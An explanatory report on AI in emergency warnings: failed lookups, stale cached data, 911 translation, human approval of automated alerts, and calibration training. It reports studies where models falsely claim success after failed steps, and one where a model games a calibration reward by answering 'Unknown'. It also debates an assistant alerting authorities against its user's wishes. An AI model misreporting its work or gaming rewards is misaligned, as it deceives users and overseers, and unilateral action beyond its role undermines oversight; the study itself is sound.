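The model was reliable when the software reported that the lookup had failed, and much less reliable when it had to infer the failure. An empty result is the nearest equivalent to a failed alert check, because an alert feed can produce an empty list both when it is broken and when there are no alerts. Software that fetches alerts should therefore return an explicit error whenever it cannot reach the feed.

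Models also rarely expressed partial doubt. Only one of 5,111 answers gave a value with a warning that it might be wrong.

The researchers then told the model to begin each answer with a line marking the lookup as OK or FAILED, and unfounded answers fell from 14.1 percent to 0.87 percent. Telling the model to verify the data, without giving it a way to record a failure, reduced them only to 6.5 percent. Most of this work used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and smaller models had higher error rates, so the strongest current models may well make fewer such mistakes.

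Newer models are not always better at admitting that a step has failed. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a lookup or other step had visibly failed, and counted how often the models claimed success anyway. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 34 percent of answers and GPT-5.6 Terra in 25 percent, compared with 6 percent for the older and much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

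An instruction to be open about failures reduced the rate to 3 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. A form with separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action reduced it to 0 and 2 percent, respectively. The instruction worked far better here than in the weather study, perhaps because these models received an error while the weather model received nothing.

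In the three larger models, the errors came mostly from tasks in which the user demanded a choice between fixed answers. With no special instruction, the models falsely claimed success in 85 percent of their answers to those tasks. Urgent requests without such a demand led to almost no errors. The two kinds of request came with different tasks, so the wording may not be the only cause of the difference. The result is still worrying because frightened people often want a yes or no.

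A model can refuse to guess at a fact and still recommend an action. If a user asks "Yes or no, is there an evacuation order for my street?", the model can reply that the check failed and that anyone near the fire should leave if they can do so safely. Neither study included lookups that worked, so they don't show whether a model with these instructions would sometimes report a failure when the lookup had returned an alert, which could keep a real warning from the user.

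### When the information is old

A lookup can also succeed but return a page that is hours out of date. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), Chen, Canini and colleagues tested the search services that AI companies sell to developers. They asked for the current value of eight public data feeds, including the US Geological Survey's list of earthquakes, every 45 minutes for about three days. Google's answers were usually current, but OpenAI's were typically about an hour old, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven.

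To save time and money, the services store copies of pages and reuse them to answer later questions, including other customers' questions. The answer doesn't show the user how old the copy is. If a chatbot had relied on an eleven-hour-old copy of the alerts page at 3:00 a.m. on the night of the Texas flood, it could truthfully have reported that it had checked the page. But the copy would have dated from 4:00 the previous afternoon, nine hours before the flash flood warning for Hunt.

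The services also stored failed page loads. After a broken page recovered, Anthropic's service did not fetch it again for the rest of the test, up to about 11 hours, and its answers kept describing the page as broken. The Hawaii emergency agency's website crashed during the false missile alert. A chatbot that stored failures this way could have kept reporting that the site was down long after people could read the correction there.

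These services may be unable to read some official information even when it is current. OpenAI's service refused 98 percent of the public XML files that the researchers asked it to read, and Common Alerting Protocol messages are XML files. It could still read an alert if the same text was on an ordinary web page. None of the services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could read text that a page loads with JavaScript, as many interactive maps do.

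Google's service failed every time it tried to read the earthquake feed, but the model gave a time anyway, and none of its answers matched any value the feed had ever contained. The test used a small Google model, and a stronger one might have reported the failure. The age of the stored copies, however, depends on the company's retrieval system, so a more capable model connected to the same system would receive the same old page. The companies can change these systems at any time, as Anthropic partly did during the study. An assistant that fetches alerts directly from the weather service, as Fadurudeen's does, avoids the stored copies.

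For ordinary news, a delay of a few hours matters less. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reports in February 2026, and the best answered more than 90 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly. But when a question contained a subtle false assumption, accuracy ranged from 19 to 70 percent, according to the researchers' summary. Someone in Altadena who had read that the fire was moving east might have asked, "Since the fire is moving east, how long should I stay home?" A good answer would have to question whether the fire was moving east before addressing how long to stay home.

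### Conflicting reports from the public

During a disaster, a model that scans social media finds accurate reports mixed with rumors and mistakes. Some researchers have asked such models to judge which reports to believe.

*LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto, 2026) used a collection of more than 200,000 Twitter posts about six earthquakes between 2014 and 2021. A model sorted the posts by subject, such as injuries or damaged buildings. It then compared each post with the US Geological Survey's estimates of the earthquake's shaking, deaths and economic losses. It rated the post's plausibility from 1 to 5 and its own confidence in that rating from 0 to 100. The researchers repeated this three times for each post and averaged the results.

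The published scores cover about 28,700 posts. The plausibility ratings ranged from 1 to 5, but many of the confidence ratings were 100. When the researchers had the model write separate reports from posts with different ratings, some reports differed noticeably from a summary of all the posts and others hardly differed.

The researchers didn't compare the model's ratings with what had actually happened, so the study doesn't show that the ratings were right. It shows only that they varied between posts, as random ratings would. The model also judged each post against a fixed estimate for the earthquake, whether people wrote it minutes or days after the shaking. Early in a real emergency, that estimate might be incomplete or wrong. The researchers chose the model, Gemma 2 9B, for its speed, and it was small and more than two years old. A stronger model would probably judge posts better, but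 its ratings would still need to be tested against confirmed damage.

A low plausibility rating is not a good reason to discard a report. Douglas and colleagues cite the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, which brought down a high-rise building in Bangkok although the city had little other structural damage. A post about the collapse could have looked implausible beside estimates for the region. The 911 calls from west Altadena also conflicted with what commanders believed about the fire. When a report would matter a great deal if true, its conflict with the official picture is a reason to check it quickly.

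Giving a model more evidence does not always improve its judgment. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested GPT-4o and a Llama model on early warning in conflict zones. In the places with the least coverage, Llama did better without evidence than either model did with it, but still only matched a rule of always predicting trouble. A simple statistical model outperformed both language models and the rule in those places. Both language models are old, so this is weak evidence about the strongest ones, but any new warning system should still have to beat a simple rule.

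*SIREN* (Ni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI systems for weather analysis on 600 questions about severe weather in the United States in 2021. The questions included whether to issue a warning and what it should tell people to do. The paper concluded that the systems were far from ready for operational use. It also presented the researchers' own system, which did better, partly because it could consult similar events from earlier years. The researchers therefore had some interest in finding the other systems inadequate.

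### A translation tool at a 911 center

Emergency services already use AI when staff cannot tell whether its output is right. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, studied a 911 center in Ohio that serves a city of 900,000 people and had begun using software to translate text messages to and from 55 languages. Two of the researchers visited in September 2025 with two colleagues who spoke Arabic and Nepali, and tested the system with typical messages, including misspellings and dialect.

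Both speakers had trouble with the software. The only Arabic it supported was Modern Standard, which people seldom use in text messages, and it struggled with dialect words and spellings. It recognized Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. The colleague testing it in Nepali did not know how to use a Devanagari keyboard and could not find all the symbols he needed. Messages in non-Latin scripts also worked only on AT&T's network.

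The dispatcher sees the original message and the translation, but usually cannot read the original. The person texting sees neither the translation nor the language the software has detected, and is not told that a machine is translating. If the software turned "the man has left" into "the man is on the left", both people could miss the error. The supplier had given the center no accuracy data, and no human translator checked the messages, even afterward.

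This was one visit to one center, and Court and colleagues did not measure how often the software made mistakes and were not certain what kind of model it used. The strongest current language models are probably better at dialects and at Nepali written in Latin letters, but the center had no way to know how well its product worked. The center also had human interpreters for voice calls, and its staff preferred people to call if they safely could, although a local news report had presented the texting service as a replacement for interpreters.

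Court and colleagues recommend showing both the texter and the dispatcher the detected language and the translation. Someone texting in Nepali may know enough English to notice a serious mistake that a dispatcher who knows no Nepali would miss.

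## Whether an AI system should send a warning without human approval

Dispatchers at the Ohio 911 center read every translated message, but they usually cannot tell whether the translation is right. An official with two minutes to approve an alert written by software could be just as unable to judge it. If so, waiting for approval delays the alert without making it safer.

### Four ways to divide the work

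An alerting authority can give an AI system more or less control over sending.

| Arrangement | Delay | Errors | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, a person sends | As long as the person takes | The person may catch mistakes, but may also hold back a real warning | The official who sends it |
| AI recommends, a person must respond by a deadline | At most the deadline, if the alert then goes out by default | Review may be hurried, and nobody reviews the alert if the person doesn't respond | The official who responds, or whoever chose the default |
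| AI sends within limits approved in advance | Seconds | Mistakes inside the limits reach the public | The authority that approved the limits |
| AI sends freely | Seconds | Mistakes about any hazard, place or instruction reach the public | Unclear, because nobody approved the alert or the conditions for sending it |

A deadline is only useful if the authority has decided what happens when nobody answers. Suppose a system recommends 100 warnings, of which 40 concern real dangers and 60 are false, and the duty officer fails to answer one in ten of each kind. With the losses used earlier (1 for a false alarm, 20 for a missed danger), staying silent by default would miss four real dangers, a loss of 80. Sending by default would issue six false alarms, a loss of 6.

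If software had recommended an alert for west Altadena as soon as firefighters radioed that the Eaton Fire was moving west, and the alert had gone out automatically unless someone stopped it within ten minutes, people would have received it almost an hour earlier than they did.

Accountability can be unclear even when a person is involved. Court and colleagues found that the state of Ohio had a detailed policy on buying and governing AI, but the city running the 911 center had none for its own departments. They argue that when such a product causes harm, it is often unclear who, if anyone, can be held accountable. It would make little sense to hold a dispatcher accountable for a Nepali message they cannot read.

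### The argument for automatic sending

The case for removing human approval has three premises: delay leads to deaths, approval causes delay, and approval prevents too few errors to make up for those deaths. If all three are true for a type of warning, an AI system should send it without human approval.

The first premise is true of only some hazards. Waiting ten minutes for human approval would use up all the warning time for an earthquake but hardly any for a tsunami from across the ocean.

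The second premise is true, but approval is often a small part of the delay. Los Angeles County's commanders took 42 minutes after the radio call, but part of that time went to working out where the fire was going, which software would also have had to do. Defenders of human approval can also point out that an authority could keep a person's judgment and remove most of the waiting by letting its duty officer send alerts without asking a superior. American weather forecasters already send their most urgent warnings to phones without any county official's consent.

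The third premise is the hardest to assess because it depends on how good the reviewer is. The table below uses invented figures in which a careful reviewer stops 80 percent of false warnings and 2 percent of real ones, while a deferential reviewer, who nearly always agrees with the software, stops 20 percent of false warnings and 0.5 percent of real ones. The last column assumes that a warning loses its value at a steady rate over an hour.

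| Reviewer and system | Loss avoided by stopping false warnings | Loss from blocking real warnings | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer; 40 real and 60 false warnings | 48 | 16 | About 2.5 minutes |
| Deferential reviewer; the same warnings | 12 | 4 | About 36 seconds |
| Careful reviewer; better system with 40 real and 10 false warnings | 8 | 16 | None |

Under these assumptions, a careful reviewer helps only if they are quick, and a reviewer who tends to defer to the system helps very little. If the system becomes more accurate, even instant review does more harm than good, because there are few false warnings left to stop and the reviewer still blocks some real ones.

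Defenders of approval can best reply that the table assigns the same loss to every false alarm. Suppose one of the 60 false warnings would have told a whole city to leave, at a loss of 200 instead of 1. The careful reviewer would probably stop it, and that would justify a delay of about 15 minutes. Software can make such a mistake very quickly and in many places at once, since a hundred counties might run the same product. People make large mistakes too, as Washington State's staff did when they sounded the tsunami sirens, but a tired officer's mistake in one county doesn't cause the same mistake in others.

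This reply supports requiring human approval for large or burdensome warnings more than for small ones. An authority could let an AI system tell residents of a few streets to close their windows, but require a person to approve any warning telling a whole town to evacuate.

A reviewer also needs information that the software lacks or has misjudged. The safety staff who dismissed the weapon alert in Baltimore County could look at the picture themselves. An official who sees only the software's summary of forty 911 calls has little basis for disagreeing with it.

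### How readily people follow machines

Experiments suggest that many people under pressure would act more like the deferential reviewer. In a study published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026, researchers at the University of California, Merced, put about 300 students in a virtual copy of a real laboratory building, guided by a robot. The Korean news article *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026) describes the set-up. The robot took two wrong turns on the way and admitted its mistakes. Then a fire or a shooting began, and the robot told the participants that there was an emergency and that they should follow it. A device around the neck gave off the smell of smoke, a heater blew warm air, and those in the shooting scenario heard screams and breaking glass.

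A robot tried to lead people past safe exits and hiding places toward danger, and 59 percent followed it. When the robot had a human shape, 69 percent followed, compared with 49 percent when it did not. When the robot lost power, everyone fled or hid, which suggests that they took the danger seriously.

Some participants may have followed the robot because they thought the experimenters wanted them to, and that pressure would also have been absent when the robot was switched off. 홍 also doesn't report how many would have followed a human guide. The virtual setting seems to be a smaller problem. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* compared a robot-guided evacuation in virtual reality with the same one in a real building and found similar exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot.

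GTRI, Georgia Tech's research institute, describes an earlier experiment with a mock fire in a real building. People followed a robot toward an unfamiliar exit even though it had already proved unreliable. They began to question it only when it made mistakes during the mock fire.

These people were being evacuated, though, whereas an official who approves an alert judges a recommendation at a desk. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and Clingo, 2024) describes a task closer to the official's. Participants in a simulated drone mission decided whether a target was an enemy, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. UC Merced's *Study* (2024) reports that about two-thirds of them changed their minds when the robot disagreed, although the researchers had told them that its advice could be wrong.

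Trained emergency staff might resist bad advice better than students do, and text on a screen may influence people less than a robot does, especially one shaped like a person. But the drone study shows that telling reviewers that a system makes mistakes is not enough to make them resist bad advice. An authority could instead ask the officer to read the original reports and give a judgment before seeing the software's recommendation. That would take longer, so it suits floods better than gas leaks.

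Over-trust also makes a wrong instruction to the public more harmful. UC Merced reports that in one of its laboratory's studies, over half of the participants delayed evacuating because a robot told them to stay. By contrast, people who receive an ordinary public alert usually look for confirmation before acting. A chatbot that answers a frightened person's questions one after another may have less influence than the robot but more than an ordinary alert, though nobody seems to have measured this in a real disaster.

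### Earthquake alerts without human approval

For years, earthquake early warning systems have issued alerts without a person approving each one. An earthquake sends out a fast, weak wave and a slower, more damaging one. Sensors near the source detect the first, and software estimates the size of the earthquake and alerts people before the second reaches them. According to *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela* (Simon, 2026), the slower wave travels at 3 to 3.5 kilometers a second. If an official took 30 seconds to approve an alert, the wave would travel about 100 kilometers before the alert went out.

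The response is also cheap. People drop to the floor, take cover and hold on, and if nothing happens they have lost a minute.

#### ShakeAlert

ShakeAlert is the US Geological Survey's system for California, Oregon and Washington. It has nearly 1,700 stations in those states and also uses data from neighboring states, according to a press text from Rep. Kevin Mullin's office. It has issued more than 170 accurate alerts since 2019, according to a news video on Dailymotion.

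On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. Alerts went out through the Wireless Emergency Alert system, the MyShake app and phone operating systems. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told KQED that it was the system's first "through and through" false alert. Earlier mistaken alerts were about real earthquakes but went to too many people.

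If both counts are right, fewer than 1 percent of ShakeAlert's alerts were wholly false. The Geological Survey canceled this alert quickly, but some 911 centers received many calls and Carson City began emergency preparations. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025), members of Congress asked why the alert had reached people hundreds of miles away and what criteria determine whether an alert goes out.

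USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) explains why five stations seemed to have detected an earthquake. Three gave false readings because of the same faulty communications with Reno, the fourth had a broken seismometer, and the fifth picked up local noise. These three separate faults looked like five pieces of evidence to the software, and its safeguards against such signals failed.

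A person could not have checked the stations in time to help anyone in Carson City. But strong waves would have taken roughly 90 seconds to reach San Francisco, about 300 kilometers away, and stations in between would have detected a real earthquake first. Software could alert people near the source immediately and wait for data from those stations before alerting people farther away, who would lose little by the delay.

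#### Android Earthquake Alerts

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts uses phones as sensors. When a still phone detects shaking, it signals Google's servers, which check for the pattern of an earthquake across many phones. The system sends a "Be Aware" message for weak shaking. For stronger shaking, it sends a "Take Action" alert, which fills the screen and makes a loud noise even if the phone is silenced.

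In *Android Earthquake Alerts*, Stogaitis (2025) reports for Google that its Android alert system had detected more than 18,000 earthquakes by July 2025 and sent 790 million alerts for over 2,000 of them. In *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system*, Timmer (2025) counts three false alerts among roughly 1,300 alerted events, or about 0.2 percent. Thunderstorms caused two, and the third occurred when a different alert made many phones vibrate at once.

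The system's worst failure was a missed warning for the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck south-eastern Turkey at 4:17 a.m. on 6 February 2023. That earthquake and another later the same day killed more than 55,000 people. BBC News' *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* (2025) reports that Google could have sent Take Action alerts to ten million people, with up to 35 seconds of warning, but sent only 469. Most people were asleep, and the article points out that only the louder Take Action alert would have woken them.

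The software had estimated a magnitude of 4.5 to 4.9, according to TRT World's *Google admits its earthquake alert system failed to warn millions*. The real earthquake released more than 20,000 times as much energy. Google's engineers later improved the software and simulated the first earthquake again. This time it produced ten million Take Action alerts and 67 million weaker ones, 9to5Google reports. The result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew the correct result when they improved the software.

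Human approval would not have prevented this miss. An approver sees only the alerts that software proposes, and this software did not propose a Take Action alert for most of the people in danger. To catch a miss, a person has to watch the original evidence and be able to start a warning, and nobody can do that fast enough for an earthquake.

Results since then have been better. In April 2025, the system detected a magnitude 6.2 earthquake off Turkey's Marmara coast in 5.31 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users. For that earthquake, Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2026) report 90 percent true positives and 99 percent precision in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*. Because the earthquake was real, these figures measure how well the alerts matched the places that shook, not how often the system reports an earthquake that never happened. In June 2026,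 two earthquakes above magnitude 7 killed more than 2,000 people in Venezuela. The system sent 11.4 million alerts, including 1.4 million of the strongest kind. Simon writes that the alerts may have saved several hundred people.

Even automatic alerts often arrive after shaking has begun. Science Media Centre Spain's *Android earthquake early warning system proves effective on smartphones* summarizes a user survey in which 36 percent received the alert before they noticed shaking, 28 percent during it and 23 percent afterward. Users don't seem to mind alerts without shaking, since Stogaitis reports that 79 percent of respondents who felt nothing still found the alert very helpful. But the roughly 1.5 million respondents were a tiny share of those alerted, and anyone who had turned the alerts off in annoyance would not have been asked again.

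Google, which is not an alerting authority, sets the limits for these alerts. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain notes that civil protection agencies therefore do not make the decision to warn the public. According to TechSpot, the seismologist Harold Tobin told Nature that Google has a responsibility to be very transparent about how the system works so that civil authorities can judge it for themselves. The BBC report on the system's failure in Turkey appeared almost two and a half years after the earthquake, which is a long time for those authorities to wait for such information.

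### Why a language model is different

The success of earthquake alerts does not show that a language model should order evacuations on its own. Earthquake software detects one kind of event, and engineers know from the physics of seismic waves what a real one should look like. A model reading 911 calls, social media and news has to handle rumors, jokes, repeated reports and deliberate hoaxes. Someone who wants to cause a panic can write a hundred false posts much more easily than they can trigger false readings on a hundred seismometers.

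Android's earthquake system and a county's AI alert system also differ in how much experience supports them. A system would need to send about 300 alerts in a row without a serious error, such as the wrong town, to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of its alerts contain one. Android detected about that many earthquakes in an average month. A county that sends ten alerts a year would need 30 years to reach 300, and it would replace the model many times in that period.

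A model that does well on written disaster exercises could still misread a live feed of gauges, maps and incomplete messages. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models on six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in writing. When the same models controlled a simulated robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the tests to bring out failures, so these are not real-world rates.

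Even so, a person is not necessarily the better judge. A strong model can read every call within seconds and may notice a pattern that a dispatcher misses. As such models improve, more of them will fit the third row of the reviewer table, and insisting on human approval will be harder to defend. For now, few warning systems based on language models have evidence that they belong in that row.

Officials can get some of the benefits of automatic warnings sooner by approving limits in advance. A county could let software sound a siren at riverside camps whenever the weather service issues a flash flood warning for that stretch of river. This needs no language model, and on the night of the Texas flood, such a siren could have woken Camp Mystic at 1:14 a.m. When the only evidence of a fire is conflicting 911 calls, a model could recommend an alert and give a person a short deadline to approve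 or reject it. If the person doesn't respond in time, the alert could go out by default, provided it asks people only to get ready to leave.

### Who may lawfully send a warning

In the United States, a state or local agency that wants to send Wireless Emergency Alerts must sign an agreement with the Federal Emergency Management Agency, complete training, and get permission for the types of alert it will send and the areas it will cover. An AI company without this authorization cannot use the system, even if its model detects a fire. But an agency with access may automate its alerts, as with ShakeAlert earthquake warnings.

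Federal Communications Commission rules prohibit broadcasting the Emergency Alert System's codes or attention signal, or an imitation of them, outside a real emergency, an authorized test or a few other permitted uses. In 2015 the radio company iHeart agreed to pay $1 million after a syndicated show played the tones as part of a joke and set off alerts in several states. Under a separate federal law, a person who knowingly publishes a fake weather warning and presents it as the government's can be imprisoned for up to 90 days.

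These American rules protect official channels and punish impostors. They don't generally stop a private company from warning people in its own name, so Google can send earthquake alerts. A chatbot that issued a false warning by mistake would probably not break them, though someone injured by following its advice might sue the company that runs it.

Some other countries are stricter. Japan's Meteorological Service Act allows only the national weather agency to issue warnings of tsunamis, floods and several other natural hazards, with narrow exceptions. India's Disaster Management Act allows up to a year in prison for circulating a false disaster warning that leads to panic. An AI assistant that issues warnings the same way everywhere could therefore break the law in Japan even if it complies with the law in California.

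### An assistant that notices a danger

A general-purpose AI assistant may notice signs of danger while working on an unrelated task. Suppose an engineer asks an assistant to tidy up a week of inspection logs from a dam, and it notices that seepage has doubled every day. It could tell the engineer, contact officials or warn the public.

The assistant should almost always tell the engineer, who can read the warning in a minute and may know at once that someone replaced the gauge on Monday. The assistant should put the danger at the top of its answer, explain which readings are worrying and recommend calling the dam's emergency contact. If the user is in danger, such as someone who describes a smell of gas at home, the assistant should tell them to get out and then call for help.

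Contacting officials directly is riskier because an AI assistant talks to so many people. If it had 100 million conversations a day and wrongly reported a danger in 1 of every 100,000, emergency services would receive 1,000 false reports a day. The assistant often doesn't know where the user is, and it may mistake a training exercise or a chapter of a novel for a real emergency. It can avoid most of these errors by offering to place the call or write the message and letting the user decide.

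Warning the public directly is the weakest option because the assistant has no agreed warning area, no duty officer to answer questions and no sure way to reach the same people with a correction. If it posted about the dam on social media, residents might flee before the engineer had checked the gauge.

The difficult case is an engineer who responds by telling the assistant to leave the seepage out of the report. A human colleague would have good reason to go to the regulator. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics requires engineers who are overruled when lives are at risk to notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. It is hard to explain to people downstream why an assistant that saw the same readings should do less.

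Two leading developers take a cautious approach to this in their published rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude to point users to emergency services or basic safety information when life is at risk, regardless of instructions from the business deploying it. It accepts that reporting severe human misconduct to outsiders without authorization could be justified in principle. But it tells Claude to basically rule this out for now, because Anthropic does not think the model's judgment is good enough and society has not prepared for such reports. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists whistleblowing and vigilantism among the goals that a model must not adopt on its own.

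Both rules concern human wrongdoing, so they fit the engineer who hides the seepage better than a flood that nobody has noticed. Under these rules, the assistant can still refuse to write a misleading report, repeat the warning and tell the engineer whom to call. It can also use a channel for safety concerns if the dam's operator has given it one.

A developer can also have its own staff review a model's warnings before they reach the authorities. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its human reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others in a conversation, they may refer it to the police. A similar team could review warnings about failing dams and gas leaks. For a dam, staff could phone the operator to check the gauge reading before calling the county, but the team would need people on duty at all hours and would have to know which dam the logs came from.

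## How a model could be trained to warn well

Suppose a model knows about a dam that has a 30 percent chance of failing tonight, but gives no clear warning. It may have estimated the chance at only 2 percent. It may have estimated 30 percent but treated a false alarm as being as bad as failing to warn of a real disaster. It may not have noticed that it didn't know how many people live downstream. Or it may have decided to warn people but written something so vague that nobody recognized it as a warning.

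Each of these failures needs different training. A model learns to estimate probabilities by training on records of what happened, to weigh harms by making practice decisions, to notice missing information by training on incomplete examples, and to write alerts by training on good ones. Researchers have made progress on all four skills, mostly with small models and mostly outside emergencies. Nobody seems to have combined them in a system for warning the public.

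### Estimating the probability

To train a model to give honest probabilities, developers can penalize it with a proper scoring rule, a formula whose average penalty is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. A common choice is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the danger came and 0 if it did not. If the true chance of a flood is 30 percent, the model gets the lowest average penalty by saying 30 percent.

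| Forecast | Penalty if it floods | Penalty if it does not | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

If the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome, rather than the square of that gap, the model would learn to forecast 0 percent for any danger that was less likely than not. For a danger with a 30 percent chance of happening, an honest forecast would bring an average penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of 0 percent would bring only 0.30.

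The Brier score also has a weakness here, because it penalizes an error by its size, whether or not the error changes the decision to warn. If the true chance is 5 percent and the model puts it at 1 percent, the average penalty rises by only 0.0016, the same as if the true chance is 50 percent and the model puts it at 46. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, as earlier sections assumed, only the first error changes the decision, and it prevents a justified warning. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalizes the first error about 13 times as heavily as the second. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also describes how to build a proper rule with extra weight on chosen thresholds, so a trainer could focus on probabilities near 5 percent.

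Developers can use these scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the model tends to become overconfident. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model state its confidence with each answer, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward. On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points, compared with 37 under the usual reward. Accuracy was only slightly lower, at 62.1 percent compared with 63.0.

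The improvement only partly carried over to other subjects. On six question sets that the model had not trained on, the gap was 21 points, compared with 46 under the usual reward and 40 before any training. But a system that is off by 21 points on average can't distinguish a 1 percent danger from a 10 percent one.

A model can also learn to score well without being useful. When Tan and colleagues rewarded a small model only for calibration, it learned to give wrong answers, or simply "Unknown", with a stated confidence near zero, which was perfectly calibrated. When they also rewarded correct answers but doubled the Brier penalty, the model did this only on some questions. On one question set, its accuracy fell from 63 to 53 percent on easy questions and from 21 to 10 percent on hard ones. Damani and colleagues' weighting gives a model no incentive to sacrifice accuracy for calibration.

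If a warning model chooses its own claims, it can choose easy ones, such as "Heavy rain is possible somewhere in the state this week," which is nearly always safe to say. The trainer should therefore set the place, period and event before the model gives its probability.

Some projects already train models on real events in this way. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained forecasting agents for eight days in a row, scoring each forecast once the outcome was known, and the forecasts generally improved. In *AlphaBet* (2026), a model forecasts the same event on several dates and receives a reward for each forecast. This is closer to an emergency, where the evidence changes by the hour. However, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good, because a 5 percent danger that comes true does not prove that 5 percent was wrong. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*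 (2026) cautions that rewarding single outcomes can lead models to produce reasoning that rationalizes what happened.

An authority also should not assume that a model is well calibrated after training. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested several models built to give quick decisions with a score that works like a probability. One model's calibration error was about 3 points on one dataset and 29 on another. The paper also set a limit on the share of harmful items among those a system let through. Simple ways of choosing the cutoff, such as trusting the model's own score, exceeded the limit in about half of the cases. A method that accepted a cutoff only after a statistical test on fresh examples exceeded the limit in 7.8 percent.

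### Applying the costs

Yamin and colleagues, who derived the warning threshold described earlier, trained models to turn a probability into a decision. Strong models already do this fairly well, but the researchers wanted to help organizations that must run a model on their own hardware, such as a county office that has lost its internet connection in a storm. They therefore used six small open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, the largest with 12 billion parameters.

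The researchers took 20 public datasets on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions, machine failures and spam, and turned ten records from each into short descriptions. One describes a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine courses. The model has to decide whether to act, which here means offering academic support. The penalty is 100 for needless support and 1,000 for not helping a student who then drops out, so the model should act if the chance of dropping out is at least 9.1 percent.

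Each of the 200 cases came with five pairs of costs, which set the threshold at 9.1, 16.7, 50, 83.3 or 90.9 percent. Each pair was worded in eight ways, none of which stated the threshold. Some wordings described an intervention, an insurance policy, a bet, a contract or a choice between a flat fee and a contingent one, and two gave only a ratio.

The design separates two mistakes that look alike from outside. Suppose a model reads a dam's inspection log and estimates a 10 percent chance of failure. Someone then tells it that missing a failure is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If the model raises its estimate to 40 percent, the stakes have distorted the estimate, because the log has not changed. If it keeps the estimate at 10 percent but recommends silence, it has failed to act on the estimate, because a 10 percent chance justifies a warning at those stakes. The distorted estimate leads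 to the right action here, so a test of decisions alone would not detect the error, but the error would reach the public if the alert included the inflated figure.

To measure the first mistake, the researchers asked for the probability five times without mentioning costs and averaged the answers. They then started a new conversation, stated the costs, and asked for a probability and an action together, allowing for random variation in the model's answers. To measure the second mistake, they checked whether the action was the best one given the probability in the same reply.

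Each model trained on examples that gave its own original probability, followed by the action that this probability justified. One version used answers without reasoning, and another used written-out reasoning.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that contradict the stated probability, bare answers | About 25–50% | Lower for every model, but still 16–43% with unfamiliar kinds of wording |
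| The same, with reasoning | 5–50% | Under 2% with familiar wording for three of the better models |
| Shift in the probability once costs appear, bare answers | 16–24 points | 2–12 points |

What the models learned about costs transferred well to new subjects. When they answered without reasoning, five of the six made only slightly more contradictory decisions in the five subjects kept out of training than in the others, and the sixth made fewer. The models had more trouble with new wording, and when they reasoned first, three did worse on unfamiliar kinds of wording than they had before training. By contrast, new wording hardly affected how steady the models kept the probability, but new subjects made the shifts two to three times as large.

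None of this tested public warnings, since the cases involved no floods or fires, set no deadline and didn't require the model to write a message. The training also taught consistency rather than accuracy, because the researchers never used the real outcomes as targets. If a model estimated a danger at 2 percent when the real chance was 40 percent, this training would teach it to consistently give no warning.

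An authority may not need to train a model in this skill if it has written down how much harm a false alarm or a missed warning would do. One line of ordinary code can then compare a probability with a threshold, without the mistakes a model might make. The training is more useful for a chatbot that has to work out those harms from a conversation, for example when a user mentions having a newborn and no car.

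### Noticing what is missing

In another experiment, Yamin and colleagues removed one or both costs from half of the cases. They filled each gap with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as "The intervention takes about 45 minutes to carry out", so that the prompt did not look incomplete. The model had to give a probability, identify any missing costs, and make a decision only if both costs were present.

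Before training, models giving bare answers correctly identified what was missing in 11 to 43 percent of cases. After training, the smallest Gemma model did so in 85 percent of cases and the others in at least 93 percent. But the models trained on this task did less well on the decision itself, and contradicted their own probabilities in 12 to 27 percent of the complete cases.

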